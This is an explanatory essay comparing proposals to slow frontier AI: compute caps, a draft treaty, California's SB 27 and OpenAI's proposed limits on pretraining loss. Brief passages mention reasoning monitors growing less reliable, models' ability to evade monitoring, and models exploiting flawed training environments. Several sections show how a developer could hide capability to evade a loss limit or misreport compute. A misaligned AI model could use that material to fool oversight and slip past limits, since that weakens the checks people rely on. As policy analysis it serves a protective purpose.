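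The plan covers most of what a critical limit needs. A regulator could block a training run before it began. MAGIC would hold regular drills to find out how long it takes to halt a run or withdraw a model from use. It could develop more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so would be safe.

Miotti also wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that their systems are safe before building them. Under the companies' own policies, as the plan describes them, development continues until tests show that a model is dangerous.

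The number, 10^24 operations, is the weak part of the cap because the evidence for it applies only to models built with the methods of 2023. Miotti considered the leading systems of that year not yet powerful enough to threaten extinction, and the largest of them had used well over 10^24 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, 10^24 operations in 2026 achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10^26 in 2023 (10^24 × 6^3), more than any known model had used by then. A cap would probably slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute for their experiments, but would not end it.

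### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a more detailed version in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 operations. It also bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, so that nobody can keep improving a large model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 may go ahead under monitoring. The draft prohibits some research as well, because better methods would make the compute limits too loose.

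To verify all this, governments would track the chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it. At the speed and utilisation used in the earlier example, 16 such chips perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second:

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15

An owner who stayed just under the registration limit would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. The owner could therefore do some unmonitored training, but would take years to reach the banned range.

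The limit on chips therefore has a clearer basis than the limit on training, because anyone can check how long evasion would take. Nobody has shown that a model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations is safe or that one trained with 2 × 10^24 is unsafe.

### California's SB 27

In December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It is aimed at the danger that AI systems will take over the work of building their successors and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*.

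The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two main rules, both starting on 1 April 2027:

- A cap on research would limit the percentage of a company's compute that it could use for frontier research. Training, experiments and the AI agents that help researchers would all count towards it.
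- A waiting period would begin whenever a developer last changed a model's parameters. During that time the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

The bill as introduced leaves both figures blank. Neither rule sets a level of ability or compute at which development must stop, so both work more like a speed limit than a critical limit.

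A cap on the percentage of compute spent on research also lets research grow as the company's total compute grows. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. If its total compute then doubled every year (an illustrative assumption), the 20% would be as much compute as the original 66% after about 21 months. The cut would still have delayed a lot of research, but the legislature or a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research at the same level.

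The bill's waiting period gives developers time to collect evidence about whether a model is safe, but it ends on a fixed date whatever they find. A dairy, by contrast, holds back a suspect batch until it has evidence that the milk is sound.

### The exemption below 10^25

Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, worry most that both rules cover only models above 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with smaller models instead. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for a newly trained model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models allowed under a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

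How serious this is depends on the length of the wait and the pace of progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a new model at the exemption limit matches an older one trained with:

10^25 × g^(waiting period in years)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After a 6-month wait | After a 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 20-fold | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
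| 50-fold | 7.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

At the central estimate of sixfold progress, a six-month wait would not let a small new model match one trained with 10^26 operations. The group's claim holds only if progress is faster or the older models took not much more than 10^25. The second condition is plausible because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. The table also shows that a company gains more by switching to small models when the waiting period is longer, which is an awkward property of the exemption.

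The same threshold affects which companies are covered. Only research spending on models above 10^25 counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might escape the cap by moving its work to models below the threshold.

Supporters have other doubts, including some about timing. One member of the group sees an even chance that an AI system will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the rules would start, and the others expect this to happen later that year. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but says much of it still needs to be worked out.

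### Checking how a company uses its chips

Under SB 27, developers would publish reports on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator could not audit them. The state's attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day.

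Developers could also choose how to count. Suppose a company owns equal numbers of two kinds of chip that do the same amount of useful work, but one is rated at twice the speed of the other. If the company runs all its research on the slower-rated chips and counts compute by rated speed, it reports a research share of 33% when the true share is 50%.

Dean and Larsen set out how an audit could work. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the time, the model and the data. Staff and AI systems then sort the jobs into research that improves capabilities and other work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it counted as other work. An outside auditor checks the result. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.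 An error of that size would not hide a company that was still spending 66% when the law allowed 20%.

Separating safety research from capabilities research is harder than counting compute, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen classify any job with some effect on capabilities as capabilities research. This makes evasion harder but also restricts work that a safety law should encourage.

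Companies could allow such checks before any law required them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, includes figures on the company's compute use and a plan to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from inside the company.

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described compute shares and waiting periods as imperfect proxies for risk. Its ideal is for outside assessors to enforce a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. That limit is tied to the hazard by definition, but it is less strict than it sounds, since a 1% chance each month compounds to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). The assessors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, so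 two competent teams could easily disagree by more than the limit. The paper acknowledges that this option would take longer to prepare and depends on subjective judgements.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that this ability underlies most of what modern AI can do and that developers should use it as a shared measure.

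A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is an average over a test text:

loss = average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measures each model's loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data, before the later stages of training. The table combines OpenAI's figures, as reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家罕见预警！AI预训练大爆发在即，人类必须设立停止点* (2026), with the next range that Pachocki expects to matter. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

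| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What happened around that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4; models could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Breakthroughs in mathematics and hacking |
| 0.76 | 47% | Internal models solved one open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", which Pachocki can't specify |

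Lower loss means a stronger model, so capping ability means setting a minimum loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects existing monitoring methods to get less reliable as models improve. After the first milestone, developers would move to a second limit with its own condition.

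This is the clearest rule for resuming in any of the proposals, because it requires progress on the safeguard that is weakening. But Pachocki leaves developers to agree on the value of the first limit and the details of the milestone.

Loss also suits monitoring better than capability tests do. A developer can measure it repeatedly during a training run and, as Kaplan notes, use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A team approaching an agreed value could stop before reaching it.

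The link to the hazard is much looser. People filled in OpenAI's table of which abilities appeared at which loss only afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted the loss at which each ability would appear. Someone setting a limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be guessing that nothing catastrophic appears at 0.72. The pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, showed that bacteria survived on one side of the line and died on the other.

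### A sudden bend in the curve

Two days after OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 appeared, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

At the older rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years. At the newer one, it would take less than five months. The faster rate therefore requires a much wider margin. Suppose that companies and governments need six months to agree on a response and put it into effect. The margin formula used for the dairy gives the room they need:

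0.156 × 0.5 = 0.078

For a limit of 0.70, the warning would have to come at about 0.78, a level OpenAI has already passed. At the older rate, a warning at 0.71 would have been early enough.

The new rate rests on less than a year of data, and others explain the bend differently. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. The loss would then have fallen rapidly because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall would slow again. In support of this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

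The measurement may also be partly responsible. OpenAI has acknowledged that its set of test code is small, and changes in how models divide text into tokens may have affected the older scores. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve. Newer models train more on code, which could improve their score on this test more than their general ability.

*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports two other comparisons that support a real but smaller change. The recent fall in loss is four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the lines. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. However, two general indexes of finished models' capabilities show no matching acceleration. METR's researchers suggest that models have also become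 better at using long chains of output, which raises test results without changing the loss.

This is good evidence that pretraining sped up at OpenAI in 2026, but weak evidence about how long the new pace will last. Whoever sets a limit on loss would still have to allow for the fast rate, because if they assumed the slow one and were wrong, developers would pass the limit before anyone was ready.

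### GPT-4o and o3

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets OpenAI's losses beside the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
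|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. If developers had agreed never to train a model to a loss below 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, the more capable model. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 in capability.

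Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments, and if one of them has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

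In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights a related problem raised by Anthropic. Companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train, and would have those methods ready when the cap ended.

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows that loss alone cannot serve as a critical limit, because a model can stay within the limit and still become much more capable. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements" and named advances outside pretraining as one of the difficulties, so the comparison is a weaker objection to that proposal. Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the hazard, but developers have much less experience measuring them.

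The concern about reinforcement learning is plausible but untested. Companies were already expanding it quickly without a cap, so it is unclear how much further a cap would push them. A second limit, on the amount of reinforcement learning or on the finished model's abilities, would reduce the incentive to expand it further.

### Comparing and cheating

Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic also uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models split the same passage into 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, a loss of 0.98 per token for the first corresponds to 0.70 for the second.

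An evaluator can solve this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, and testing every model on the same secret material. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think a reasonable third party could prepare such a test fairly easily.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover worry about cheating. They imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because −log(0) is infinite, its loss is infinite too, and it would never breach a limit on how low loss may fall.

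An auditor would notice that at once, but a developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.70 and 1 token in 200 contains a Z. If the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million, each has a loss of 13.8 instead of about 0.7, and the measured average rises to about 0.77. The model is almost as capable as before but appears to be well within the limit.

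Auditors could read the training code and data, or give a model they suspect a little extra training to bring out hidden ability. Some changes would still be hard to judge, because a company might have a genuine reason to train for a goal other than predicting the next token, or to adopt a new way of dividing text into tokens. Motives matter less in a dairy because heating milk to 72 °C kills the bacteria whatever the dairy intends, whereas a higher loss can come from a weaker model or from a trick that hides the model's ability.

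Larsen and colleagues also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company has kept to the limit. Kaplan's reply does mention evaluators working inside companies.

### The proposals side by side

| Requirement | Training cap of 10^24 | SB 27 | Common limits on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tied to the hazard | Weakly, through experience with 2023 models | No; figures still blank | Weakly, through abilities seen at earlier values |
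| Timely measurement | Yes, before training | Yes, if companies log their jobs | Yes, during training |
| Defined response | Ban on training | Court orders and fines | Stop at the limit |
| Rule for resuming | Evidence of safety | Waiting period expires | Monitoring milestone, still to be defined |
| Outside verification | International body that tracks chips | From October 2028 | Nobody named |

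The training cap most resembles a critical limit, but it is also the furthest from adoption. Leading models already use far more than 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so governments would have to halt the industry's main activity rather than only prevent larger training runs. A limit on training loss set just below that of today's best models would be much easier for companies to accept, but much less cautious.

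A cap on training compute and a limit on loss could also cover more together than either would alone. Better data and methods lower the loss that a given amount of compute can achieve, so a limit on loss would cover progress that a compute cap missed. A cap that counted all training would cover reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Neither would cover improvements that a company made by running its models for longer.

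### Buying time

The best argument for a cap is that it can reduce risk even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose that some catastrophic ability will appear at a loss between 0.76 and 0.60, and that every value in that range is equally likely. If all developers stopped at 0.70, and nothing else made their models more dangerous, they would have a 62.5% chance of avoiding it (0.10 ÷ 0.16). A critical limit gives far more assurance than that, but the cap would still greatly reduce the risk, even though nobody could justify setting it at exactly 0.70.

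Models would keep improving in other ways under a cap, so the more realistic benefit of a cap is delay. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this delay from 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis compared each model's loss after pretraining, adjusted for differences in tokens, with the finished model's score on a general capability index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap on loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

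Suppose that a dangerous ability would otherwise arrive in 12 months and that better monitoring will take 18 months to develop.

| Progress that continues under the cap | Dangerous ability arrives after | Monitoring ready in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34 months | Yes |
| 52% | 23 months | Yes |
| 75% | 16 months | No |

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result would probably be too optimistic under a real cap, because companies would move researchers and compute from pretraining to the stages the cap didn't cover. The reassuring middle row therefore deserves less confidence than the interval alone would justify. But the same test gave similar results on web text and code, which makes it less likely that loss on code is an unusual measure.

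Delay can also create risks. If companies keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use, someone could steal them, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*. They would also limit research on pretraining methods, but they support a cap even without such limits. In their view, an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time beforehand, and developers might lift the cap gradually or never. They would prefer other ways of slowing down, because they think companies may already have pretrained models good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

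The time gained is useful only if people use it. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that SB 27 could gain about a year for safety research and for negotiating federal and international rules. A cap with no milestone could expire before monitoring has improved. Pachocki's series of limits handles this better because developers would have to reach a milestone before each step. Smaller steps would also leave less unused progress to release at once.

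A cap meant to slow the approach to danger needs weaker evidence than a critical limit, because its supporters only have to show that it does so at a reasonable cost. Companies and officials would then have to avoid treating compliance with the cap as evidence of safety, as Flint's officials did with the lead action level. A developer whose model stayed above a loss of 0.70 would have kept its promise to wait, but it would still need separate evidence that the model was safe to use.
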